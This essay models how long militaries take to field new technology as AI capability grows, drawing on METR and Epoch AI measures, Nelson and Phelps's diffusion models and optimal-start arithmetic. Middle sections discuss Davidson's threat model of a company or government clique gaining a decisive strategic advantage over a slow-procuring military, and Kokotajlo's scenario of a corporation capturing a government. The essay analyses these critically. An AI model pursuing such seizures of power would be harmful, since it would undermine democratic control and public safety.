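# Modeling military adoption lag as a function of AI capability

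## What a military adoption lag is and how AI capability is measured

A military adoption lag is the time between when a capability becomes technically available and when a military has it in operational use. For most equipment, the lag lasts years. AI forecasts mostly concern when a system will be able to do some kind of work. Forecasting military power requires estimating when armed forces will be using that system, so every such forecast includes a lag, even if the forecaster never states it.

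Much of the work of bringing a new system into service is writing software, drafting documents and running tests, which AI systems increasingly do. If they take over enough of this work, the lag depends on how good AI is, and treating it as a constant, though easiest, would miss this. The lag might then shrink smoothly as AI improves, drop once AI passes some level of ability, or shrink through feedback, with AI already in service speeding up the adoption of later systems.

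### Where the clock starts and stops

A quoted adoption lag means little without its start and end points. The lag can start at a laboratory result, a public release or a decision to buy, and end when the first unit has its equipment, an authority approves the system for operations, or the whole force uses it.

The length of an adoption lag depends on which events mark its start and end, as the US Army's fitness test shows. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the Army began work on a new test in 2013, piloted it in 2017, declared it official in 2022, and replaced it with a reworked version in June 2025. Counted from 2013, the lag is four years to the pilot, nine to official adoption, and twelve to the reworked version. The lag to official adoption is five years if counted from 2017, when a worked-out test already existed.

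Software adds a complication because one platform can contain parts of very different ages. The US military has been developing the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the company Palantir, since 2017. Maven relied on computer vision for most of that time and only recently gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. About nine years passed between the start of the programme and the 2026 air campaign against Iran. The target for the language model inside the platform is much shorter. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon's January strategy requires adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release. This requirement is not evidence of performance, and the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Nine years and 30 days can still both be reasonable answers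 about Maven, because the first is the time taken to build a platform and get a force to rely on it, and the second is the time allowed for replacing a component.

### First fielding and diffusion

Fielding means giving a system to operational units, as opposed to buying, testing or piloting it. Diffusion is the spread of a fielded system across a force, and it can take much longer. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon may get new models to a few enthusiastic offices quickly but then stall in spreading them further because it lacks trained people, computing power, usable data and testing capacity.

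Two theories of military innovation explain why the gap matters. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls it an "innovation fallacy" to credit military advantage to whoever invents a technology. He argues that a state's capacity to diffuse the technology decides whether it gains a transformative advantage. According to the adoption-capacity theory of Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, the speed of adoption depends on both money and the organizational change needed to use the technology at scale. Steckler builds on both theories. His fitness test example fits Horowitz's, since new exercises need little money and no difficult technology, so nearly all of the twelve years must have gone on research, logistics and institutional argument. A single anecdote, which he picked partly because it is funny, can't be used to estimate the average lag, but it does show that an organization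 can be slow when engineering is not the obstacle.

A report from the research organization RAND draws the map on a larger scale. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three stages:

- capability existence, when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it;
- operational deployment, when widely used products or workflows include it;
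- societal transformation onset, when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

They point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, which they define as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. A military adoption lag starts at the first stage and ends before the second, because a single operational unit can have a system long before it is widely used. Military power shifts later, in the third stage.

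In RAND's framework, Sarma and colleagues also briefly suggest that the lag might depend on AI itself. They note that gaps between stages have been long in the past (productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after first adoption) but add that sufficiently capable AI might compress the stages by helping with its own deployment. They do not estimate by how much.

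### Process work and process speed

Modeling that possibility requires looking at the steps that make up the lag. Somebody writes a requirement, which states what the force needs. A contracting officer buys the system. Engineers then integrate it with existing networks and data, which can be difficult. Steckler quotes the manager of an Army AI project who said in 2024 that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Testers check whether the system does what the vendor claims. Security officials grant an authority to operate, the certification that lets software run on a government network. Units train with the system. Commanders work out doctrine, the agreed way of fighting with it, which may also mean changing force structure and supply.

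Process work is everything that must happen before a system is fielded, counted in the years it would take without AI help. Process speed is the number of years of process work that a military completes in one calendar year. Without AI the speed is one, by definition. If there are $W$ years of process work and the speed $s$ stays constant, the lag is

$$L = \frac{W}{s}.$$

If the speed changes along the way, the lag is the $L$ that satisfies

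$$\int_{t_0}^{t_0+L} s(t)\,dt = W,$$

where $t_0$ is the date of availability. An illustration with invented numbers: six years of process work take six years at speed one and three years at speed two. If the speed jumps from one to two when half the work is done, the project takes $3 + 3/2 = 4.5$ years. So a system that becomes available today can still gain from AI that arrives midway through its fielding.

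Because steps can overlap, $W$ is the length of the longest path through them. Kane and Chaudhry give 12 to 18 months for a single authority to operate, 6 to 18 months for accrediting a Pentagon computing facility (over two years for classified or complex systems), and most of a year for an engineer's security clearance. If we assume ten months for the clearance as an illustration, the three steps take 28 to 46 months in sequence but 12 to 18 months in parallel. AI that speeds up a step outside the longest path doesn't shorten the lag.

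Officials can also shorten the lag without AI by cancelling some of the work. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring. Waivers lower $W$, whereas help from AI raises $s$, so someone who observes only a shorter lag cannot tell which caused it. War makes the cause even harder to identify. Steckler expects that total war with a peer adversary would reduce most barriers, though some technical and industrial ones would remain however urgent the need. Waivers also don't always save as much time as they seem to. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators bypass systems they do not trust, so a system can be officially in service without being used.

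Steckler sorts the barriers into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing and evaluation, integration, and oversight. Some of these are plainly work that a faster worker would finish sooner, but cultural inertia and political obstacles are harder to see that way. The lag floor is the part of the lag that no increase in AI capability removes, and much of the disagreement about adoption is about its size.

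### Two measures of AI capability

A model in which the lag falls as AI improves needs a numerical measure of AI capability. The two most useful come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research institute Epoch AI.

METR measures AI capability by time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times per task, fits a logistic curve to the chance of success as a function of human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times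 faster than people.

The estimates have risen quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. By December 2025, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, according to Sarma and colleagues. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. This is probably because the suite has few long tasks. When METR (2026) described the suite in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or longer.

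On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). According to the latest figures, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures second-hand, crediting The Information, so the task length is probably best read as "several days".

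Even the better-measured values are uncertain. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, estimated that correcting for uncertain task lengths could reduce the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The choice of tasks is a larger concern for military use. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria that a program can score. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limits, reported horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use.

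Real work is messier than the tasks in these measurements. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (the OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment). These estimates are lower than METR's headline figure partly because they require a higher success rate. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 46% success rate on tasks of that length at OpenAI. A rough, illustrative reading of that result puts the 50% point at two or three hours, still far short of a work week. Naam therefore seems right about how short the tasks are that AI can reliably handle in real work, though success on longer tasks is rising steeply. At OpenAI, the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13%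 in March to 35% in October.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, nearly 40 at launch, because single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. It scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its September 2026 page for the model. The model's successor launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, so the best score may already be higher.

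An ECI score does not directly describe how much work a model can do, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, for example, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. That is much faster than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for the whole period since 2019, and a little slower than the 3.6 months that Faisal reports for recent models. The rough match with Faisal's figure is not independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models that METR measured.

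Neither scale accounts for the unevenness of AI systems' capabilities. The February edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks and failing at simpler ones, such as recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. That weakness is relevant to military adoption because fielding a military system is a very long workflow.

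### Which AI's capability matters

AI can be the system a military fields or a tool that helps it field a system. An example of the first might be a small vision model in a drone. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for such devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and that the types traditionally fielded on drones have generally plateaued on leading benchmarks. Epoch also covers smaller models less, so a planner may learn little about the drone from a rising ECI.

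The AI that assists adoption writes integration code, drafts security documentation or prepares test plans. Its capability determines how fast the process runs, and the main models in which the lag shrinks depend on that capability. This AI need not have anything in common with the system being adopted, so better language models could speed up the fielding of a missile that contains no AI.

How well AI can help depends on where it is used. A contractor's engineers may have close to frontier capability, which is what the best AI systems can do at a given date. Officials on a classified network have fielded capability, which is what the AI already in their operational use can do. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier vendors authorized on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This may narrow the difference, though each new model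 must still be admitted to those networks.

OpenAI's internal figures, reported by TechRadar, suggest which steps might speed up first. Its agents' estimated success rates were 69% on communication tasks, 58% on analysis, 43% on building research infrastructure and 25% on writing software for inference and serving systems. If defence work resembles these tasks at all, paperwork should speed up before integration does. Testing may speed up even later. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. Designing evaluations is close to the work for which Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has too few people and hardly any methods.

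Neither METR nor Epoch measures process speed, so anyone who models the lag has to assume how the lag would change with another doubling of the time horizon or another ten points of ECI.

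## A fixed lag when technical progress speeds up

The simplest model of military adoption has a lag that never changes. Equipment in service today can do what the best technology could do $L$ years ago:

$$F(t) = A(t-L),$$

where $A$ is frontier capability and $F$ is fielded capability. In terms of process work, such a military completes one year of work per calendar year however good AI becomes, so $L = W$.

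A lag that stays the same in calendar years can still mean a growing gap in technology. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one enters three seconds after the other, it is still three seconds behind at the top, but the distance between them has grown. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough to take over the world.)

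The capability gap $G$ measures that distance in years of progress at the historical pace. If technology advances at $r$ times the historical pace for the whole of the lag, then

$$G = rL.$$

If the pace varies, the gap is the total progress made during the lag:

$$G(t) = \int_{t-L}^{t} r(u)\,du.$$

If technical progress speeds up to ten times its historical pace, a military with a three-year adoption lag will be behind by as much progress as used to take 30 years.

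### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson, who has also modelled how quickly AI might take off, draws an alarming conclusion from this arithmetic in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*. His first premise is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, would make technical progress faster and faster. His second, based on what people in Washington tell him, is that the government and military will adopt new technology very slowly.

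If progress runs at 30 times its recent pace and procurement takes three years, the military deploys technology that is 90 years out of date, which Davidson rounds to a century. Even a one-year delay leaves it 30 years behind. The US military spends about $1 trillion a year, and Davidson infers that a group with technology 30 to 100 years more advanced could potentially defeat it for a hundredth of that, or $10 billion. He has in mind a private company, or a clique inside the government that bypasses normal procurement. Legitimate actors would leave the opportunity unused, because only the military has the authority to buy weapons and it is slow.

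He suggests three remedies:

- make military procurement dramatically faster during an intelligence explosion, which probably means automating it;
- delay rapid technical progress until procurement has become both very fast and safe;
- improve monitoring, so that nobody can build military technology in secret.

The first remedy lowers $L$ and the second lowers $r$. Monitoring doesn't change the gap but makes it harder to exploit. Davidson acknowledges that the first remedy will seem wrong to many people in AI safety, whose instinct is to delay military use of AI.

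The gap would take time to reach 90 years. Suppose the lag is three years and progress jumps in a single day from the historical pace to 30 times that pace. The gap is 32 years after one year and reaches 90 after three. If thirtyfold progress lasts only one year, the gap never exceeds 32 years. If the pace instead doubles every year, the gap is about 38 years when progress reaches 30 times the historical pace, because progress was much slower for most of the preceding three years. The full 90-year gap therefore requires thirtyfold progress to last as long as the procurement delay, which is possible if progress keeps accelerating but is a stronger assumption than it looks.

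### Does technical age convert into military power?

The step from a 90-year lead to a hundredth of the cost is the weakest part of the argument, and Davidson doesn't derive the ratio. If the military effect of a dollar grows by a constant percentage for each year of progress, a hundredfold advantage after 100 years requires growth of 4.7% a year. Reaching it after 30 years, the lower end of his range, requires 16.6%. If the true figure is 2%, a 90-year lead multiplies the effect of a dollar by about six, and the small actor needs some $170 billion.

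The number of units matters too. In Lanchester's square law, a standard model of attrition between forces that can all fire at each other, fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force with a hundredth of the units needs each one to be 10,000 times as effective to match its opponent. Real battles follow this law loosely at best, and a small actor might buy swarms of cheap weapons instead of a few expensive ones. But a hundredth of the budget is enough only if higher quality can make up for a very large shortfall in quantity.

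The budget comparison is also rough. A trillion dollars is one year's spending, but a challenger would have to fight a force built with decades of spending. On the other hand, much of the annual budget pays for salaries, bases and upkeep, which add little to what the force could do against a new kind of weapon.

History partly supports Davidson's argument, which needs better technology to work for a side with 1% of the money. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* credits precision strikes, stealth aircraft and networked command with the 100-hour ground victory of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq's Soviet-style forces out of Kuwait with very few casualties of its own. Similar technology defeated Iraq's regular forces quickly in 2003, but the insurgency that followed showed that such superiority does little for some objectives. The coalition was also far richer than Iraq,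 so its victories only show what better technology can do for the stronger side.

The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2018) summarizes the political scientist Stephen Biddle's account of how theories of military power differ on the role of technology. Some theories focus on one state's technological edge over another. In systemic theories, a new technology changes the balance between attack and defence for everyone, as the machine gun did in favour of defenders and the tank did in favour of attackers. Davidson's conclusion depends on one state having a technological edge over another, but if the new technology favoured defence, even a badly outdated military might be hard to dislodge.

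Kokotajlo conjectures that a 30-year lead has been enough for a decisive strategic advantage since the Industrial Revolution, and that the number of years needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. Nuclear weapons are an obvious difficulty for this view, since the basic technology is about 80 years old and still deters attacks. An attacker with a 90-year lead would need to find and disable the other side's nuclear forces, or accept retaliation.

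### What a small actor can skip

A challenger must also put its technology into use, so it has a lag of its own. If the military's lag is $L_m$ and the challenger's is $L_c$, the challenger's lead in fielded technology is

$$r(L_m - L_c).$$

At 30 times the historical pace, a challenger that takes one year to adopt new technology is 60 years ahead of a military that takes three. The lead falls to 30 years if the challenger takes two years, and to zero if it takes three. The same formula applies to two rival states, where it may matter more. A six-month difference in lag, barely noticeable today, would put one state 15 years ahead of the other.

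A company outside the procurement system could avoid much of the delay. The Cipher Brief's *A Bridge Too Small* reports that new military requirements used to go through an 800-day vetting cycle before any purchase. As an illustration, if the company saved only those 800 days while progress ran thirty times faster, its lead would still equal 66 years of progress at the original rate. But a government can remove this kind of delay by order. In 2026 the Pentagon gave the individual services authority over requirements, though the new process remains slow by industry standards.

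A challenger still has to build factories or find suppliers, test its weapons, and train people to use them, all without attracting attention. The military analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that logistics constrain physical warfare in a way that they don't constrain cyber operations. A small actor would therefore face the shortest delays with software weapons. A drone fleet would be harder to hide and slower to build.

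Even some people who expect rapid progress doubt that small actors would win. Kokotajlo quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerates, but not that a corporation could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that he imagined a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by technology, not fighting it. If he is right, the procurement lag matters less than it does for Davidson, because the company would control the existing military instead of having to defeat it.

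### Equipment that ages in service

Military equipment keeps ageing after the procurement delay ends. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates this with the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles. In its hypothetical scenario, by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years at that pace would produce a century's worth of science. Before the last of the twelve planned submarines makes its first deployment, the science would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

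The dates are consistent if the submarine's planned end of life is around 2080, since a century of progress from 2030 would take sensing to the level otherwise expected in 2130. That would mean a service life of about 40 years. If progress ran at ten times the historical pace, for example, a submarine would face as much of it in its first four years at sea as its planners had allowed for in 40. Buying the submarine faster would hardly help. The navy could replace sensors and software during refits, but it could not easily fix a hull that is too easy to detect.

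This case is more specific than Davidson's and in some ways more convincing. Missile submarines deter only while they are hard to find, so the argument doesn't need a general rule for converting the age of a military's technology into power. It does require turning sensing science into working detectors spread over large areas of ocean, which has its own lag. Pruet and colleagues mention superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make sensitive magnetic detectors more practical, but they report no confirmed breakthrough in using AI to find such superconductors.

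Pruet and colleagues also do not forecast a tenfold acceleration. They write that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They contrast Microsoft's goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI could slow science by helping researchers get good predictions from flawed theories. So $r$ is at least as uncertain as $L$, and thirtyfold progress far exceeds even Microsoft's goal.

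### Can procurement stand still while everything else speeds up?

A fixed lag is most plausible when progress is slow. For technology to advance 30 times faster, AI would have to do much of the work of designing, building and testing new things, which is also a large part of process work. If prototypes and factories come faster for everyone else, they should come faster for defence contractors too. The lag could still stay at three years because of the other parts of the process, such as approvals, laws, training, and people's willingness to change how they work.

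Davidson's post seems to have drawn no published rebuttal, but Kokotajlo's review discusses a closely related mistake of his own. In 2019 he had argued that a project leading in AI could keep a lead of a few months to a few years for long enough to gain a decisive advantage. He later realized that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leading project makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets 90% from public research, rapid public progress also moves its rivals forward. Its lead in ideas then grows a little, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

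This correction helps the military only if public research also speeds up procurement. Public research helps a rival laboratory because the laboratory can use a discovery as soon as it reads about it. A military that can read about the same discovery but needs three years to field it stays three years behind.

Several people who know the institutions doubt that faster technical progress will, by itself, speed up government adoption. Michael Horowitz distinguishes technical breakthroughs from government adoption in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, and worries that the US government will lag. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the federal government is already falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that the gap could grow as AI improves. The former navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly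 on assimilation, which he compared to setting a feast before someone whose jaw is wired shut. These are informed judgements, but none of these people has observed an institution during a thirtyfold speedup in technical progress.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has already ordered faster and riskier ways of acquiring frontier technology, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The order alone doesn't shorten the lag, but it makes it odd to assume that the process would stay entirely unchanged while technology changes faster than ever before. The fixed-lag model is therefore probably best treated as a pessimistic limit. But Davidson's worry would still apply if procurement became three times as fast, because the military would still be 30 years behind.

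### When the gap narrows

A shorter lag does not by itself mean a smaller gap. Let the pace of progress go from $r_0$ to $r_1$ while the lag goes from $L_0$ to $L_1$. The gap narrows if $r_1L_1 < r_0L_0$, or

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} < \frac{r_0}{r_1}.$$

For the military to be less far behind, the lag must shrink by a larger factor than progress speeds up. If the rate of progress doubles and the lag halves, the military is as far behind as before. The table gives examples.

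| Pace of progress (historical = 1) | Adoption lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 2 | 18 months | 3 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 30 | 3 years | 90 years |
| 30 | 1 year | 30 years |
| 30 | about 5 weeks | 3 years |

In the last row, where progress is thirty times faster, a military would have to field new technology in about five weeks to stay only three years behind. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting frontier models would be fast enough, but it covers installing a new model on existing networks and doesn't extend to new hardware such as missiles.

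The condition assumes a roughly steady pace over each lag, so it is too lenient while progress is accelerating. For example, if the pace doubles every year, and rises from 10 to 20 times the historical pace while the lag falls from three years to 18 months, the gap still grows from about 13 to 19 years of progress at the historical pace. Halving the lag removes only the earlier part of the period, when progress was slower and added less to the gap.

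Since the lag is process work divided by process speed, the gap at steady speeds is also

$$G = W\,\frac{r}{s}.$$

When the amount of process work stays the same, AI narrows the gap only if it speeds up fielding more than it speeds up technology. The military can therefore fall further behind even in a model where the lag shrinks as AI improves. The lag floor, $L_{\min}$, makes this worse, because at a steady pace the gap is never smaller than $rL_{\min}$. With an illustrative floor of six months and technology advancing thirty times as fast, the military would remain at least 15 years of progress behind, measured at the original pace, however much AI shortened the rest of the lag.

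## Lags that fall smoothly as capability rises

Economists modeled adoption lag as a function of ability long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) argued that educated people adopt new techniques sooner because they can better tell which ideas are promising. Their evidence came from American agriculture, where educated farmers tended to adopt productive innovations first, while less educated farmers were prudent to wait until others had succeeded. Nelson and Phelps admitted that some of the correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could more easily afford to educate their children.

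They turned the idea into two models. Both can describe a military if AI capability takes the place of education.

### Nelson and Phelps's two models

In the first model, the lag $w$ is a decreasing function of human capital $h$, the average education of the people in a position to innovate. With $A$ for frontier technology and $F$ for fielded technology, as in the fixed-lag model,

$$F(t) = A(t - w(h)), \qquad w'(h) < 0.$$

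If the frontier grows at a constant rate $\lambda$, fielded technology grows at the same rate from a lower level. Education helps only while the frontier is moving, and more so the faster it moves. The same is true of a shorter lag in the capability-gap calculation.

The second model describes a rate of catching up:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = c(h)\,[A(t) - F(t)].$$

The catch-up coefficient $c$ rises with education. Dividing both sides by $F$ shows that fielded technology grows at $c$ times the relative gap, $(A-F)/F$. In the long run it must grow as fast as the frontier, so the relative gap settles at

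$$\frac{A-F}{F} = \frac{\lambda}{c(h)}.$$

At this steady state, fielded technology matches the frontier of $L = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(1+\lambda/c)$ years ago, so the lag depends on how fast the frontier grows as well as on skill. Suppose, for illustration, that $c$ is one third per year. If the frontier grows at 5% a year, the lag is 2.8 years. If it grows 30 times as fast, the lag falls to 1.1 years, although nobody has become more skilled. The capability gap is then 34 years of progress at the historical pace, compared with 84 years if the lag had stayed at 2.8 years.

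The second model weakens Davidson's argument about outdated militaries even without any help from AI, because it assumes that a military twice as far behind catches up twice as fast. Nelson and Phelps made this assumption because they thought the lag should depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. A military might behave this way if it can skip generations of equipment and buy the newest, but probably not if it has to put every generation through the same offices, since those offices don't get more staff when the backlog grows.

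The models also differ if the frontier stops moving. With a three-year lag, the military in the first model is fully up to date three years later. In the second, with $c$ at one third, 37% of the original gap remains after three years and closes ever more slowly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pauses in AI development, uses the same catch-up term for a country that trails in AI and adds the country's own research. The follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month. It starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because at first 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, and that contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario and fitted the other numbers to them, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not measurements of it.

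### AI capability in place of education

In Nelson and Phelps's models, human capital, $h$, is the education of the people who decide what to adopt. Replacing it with AI capability involves several assumptions. An AI system that drafts a test plan may save an engineer weeks of work, but an official still has to read the plan and decide. The replacement works best if AI also improves the official's judgement, or if drafting and engineering make up most of the process. Sarma and colleagues describe future systems that adapt to each organization and learn on the job in ways existing AI cannot. Such systems would be much closer substitutes for an educated manager.

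Nelson and Phelps thought it somewhat unrealistic that more education would shorten the lag immediately. The problem is greater with AI because it can improve several times during one procurement, whereas education changes slowly. A modeller therefore has to decide whether the lag depends on the AI available when procurement starts, the systems that arrive during it, or the AI available at the end.

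Frontier growth and education are separate quantities in the 1966 models, so more education always narrows the gap. Better AI may raise both the growth rate of the frontier, $\lambda$, and the catch-up coefficient, $c$. If it doubles both, the relative gap does not change.

The condition $w'(h)<0$ also rules out a lag that grows with capability. The lag could grow if more capable systems needed more testing or provoked more resistance. In the language of process work, $W$ would then rise with process speed. Sarma and colleagues mention that organized opposition and new regulation could slow adoption regardless of what the technology can do. The formulas below leave out the possibility of a growing lag, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

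### Exponential and power-law decline

Nelson and Phelps require only that the lag should fall. To get numbers out of their first model, a forecaster must choose a curve. One candidate is exponential decline towards a lag floor, $L_{\min}$:

$$L(C) = L_{\min} + (L_0 - L_{\min})\,e^{-\beta(C-C_0)}.$$

Here $C$ is a capability index such as ECI, $C_0$ is its value today and $L_0$ is today's lag. Each extra point on the index removes the same percentage of what remains above the floor. The other candidate is a power law, here in the time horizon $H$:

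$$L(H) = L_{\min} + (L_0 - L_{\min})\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

Now each doubling of the time horizon removes the same percentage.

These look like competing theories, but they can be the same curve. If the index rises by $m$ points whenever the time horizon doubles, then $H/H_0 = 2^{(C-C_0)/m}$. Substituting this into the power law turns it into the exponential, with

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha \ln 2}{m}.$$

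Naam's rule of thumb puts $m$ at five ECI points. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an invented value, the part of the lag above the floor halves with every ten ECI points, or two doublings of the time horizon. The table applies this to a lag that starts at ten years and has a floor of two years. The last column instead assumes that the part above the floor falls exponentially with the time horizon itself, and it gives the same lag after the first ten points.

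| Rise in ECI | Time horizon (today = 1) | Exponential in ECI, or power law in time horizon | Exponential in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 4 | 6 years | 6 years |
| 20 | 16 | 4 years | 2.3 years |
| 30 | 64 | 3 years | 2.0 years |

Calling the decline "exponential" therefore means little until the forecaster names the scale. The last column might suit someone who thinks each extra hour of autonomous work matters as much as the one before, while the third column suits someone who thinks going from one hour to two matters as much as going from one week to two. The second view seems more natural for a process whose tasks vary widely in length, but I know of no fielding data that would settle it.

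A power law in ECI would be a mistake, because the index's zero is arbitrary. Halving the reducible part of the lag between 167 and 177 points requires an exponent of about 12. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same exponent would remove about four fifths of the reducible part over the same ten points. A power law in the time horizon doesn't have this problem, because the time horizon has a true zero.

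In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, Barr (2026) uses a power law to forecast how companies adopt AI. He starts with midpoints of 18, 36 and 60 months for three waves of adoption, and divides each by a power of a coefficient that rises with AI capability. The coefficient cannot exceed 1.35, which sets a minimum lag. With an exponent of one, for example, the 60-month midpoint could never fall below about 44 months. He also gives each industry its own sensitivity to AI progress, 0.31 for healthcare and 0.09 for construction. He calibrated these values using independent experts' assessments of how much the range of tasks AI could address in each industry grew between 2020 and 2024. The idea that the same AI shortens some organizations' lags more than others' also applies to armed forces.

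Barr's data also show how much the exponent depends on the capability scale. His capability index rises from 1.00 in 2020 to 1.90 in 2025–26, while the METR time horizon in the same table rises from one minute to at least 60 minutes. If that progress had halved a lag, a power law would need an exponent of about 1.1 on his index and 0.17 on the time horizon, so using the exponent from one scale on the other would produce badly wrong forecasts.

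### When a later project finishes first

Putting today's capability into one of these curves gives the lag for a project that starts today, assuming it uses today's AI until it ends. Suppose that fielding a system takes ten years at the process speed of year 0, and that process speed doubles every year. A project that starts in year 0 and keeps using that year's AI ends in year 10. A project that starts in year 3 and keeps using that year's AI runs eight times as fast, so it takes 1.25 years and ends in year 4.25.

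The later project finishes almost six years before the earlier one, with a system that is three years newer. It finishes first because waiting three years cuts the remaining work time by 8.75 years. In general, a later project finishes first whenever the lag falls by more than one year per calendar year.

Other fields have met the same problem. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked it out in 1999 for astronomers deciding when to buy a computer. In the present notation, with process speed growing at a rate $k$, a project finishes earliest if it starts after

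$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln(kW)$$

years. Waiting helps only if $W$ is greater than $1/k$. For computers that doubled in speed every 18 months, this threshold was 26 months, so any shorter calculation should start at once. When speed doubles yearly, the threshold is 1.44 years. The best start for ten years of process work is then after 2.8 years, and the project ends after 4.2.

*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) treats the same choice for space probes. If top speeds double every 15 years, a probe that would need 100 years to reach its target if launched today should wait 33 years, and would then arrive 55 years from now. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies the reasoning to AI training. It estimates that, as hardware and algorithms improve, training runs longer than about 14 or 15 months would be overtaken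 by runs that started later. Epoch AI lowered that limit to about nine months using newer, faster rates of progress, since faster progress allows later starters to overtake shorter projects.

How much of this applies to a military depends on whether it can change its AI tools during a project. A contract that names the tools, or a security authorization that covers only one version, might prevent this. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of corporate AI adoption, includes a parameter $\rho$ for the share of later AI progress that an installed system captures. The same parameter can describe how much later progress speeds up a project already under way. In the ten-year example, a project that starts in year 0 and captures half of later progress ends after 3.6 years, and waiting would save less than a week. If it captures only a tenth, it ends after 5.2 years,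 while the best-timed later project ends after 4.1. So partial upgrades remove most of the incentive to wait if they capture enough of later progress.

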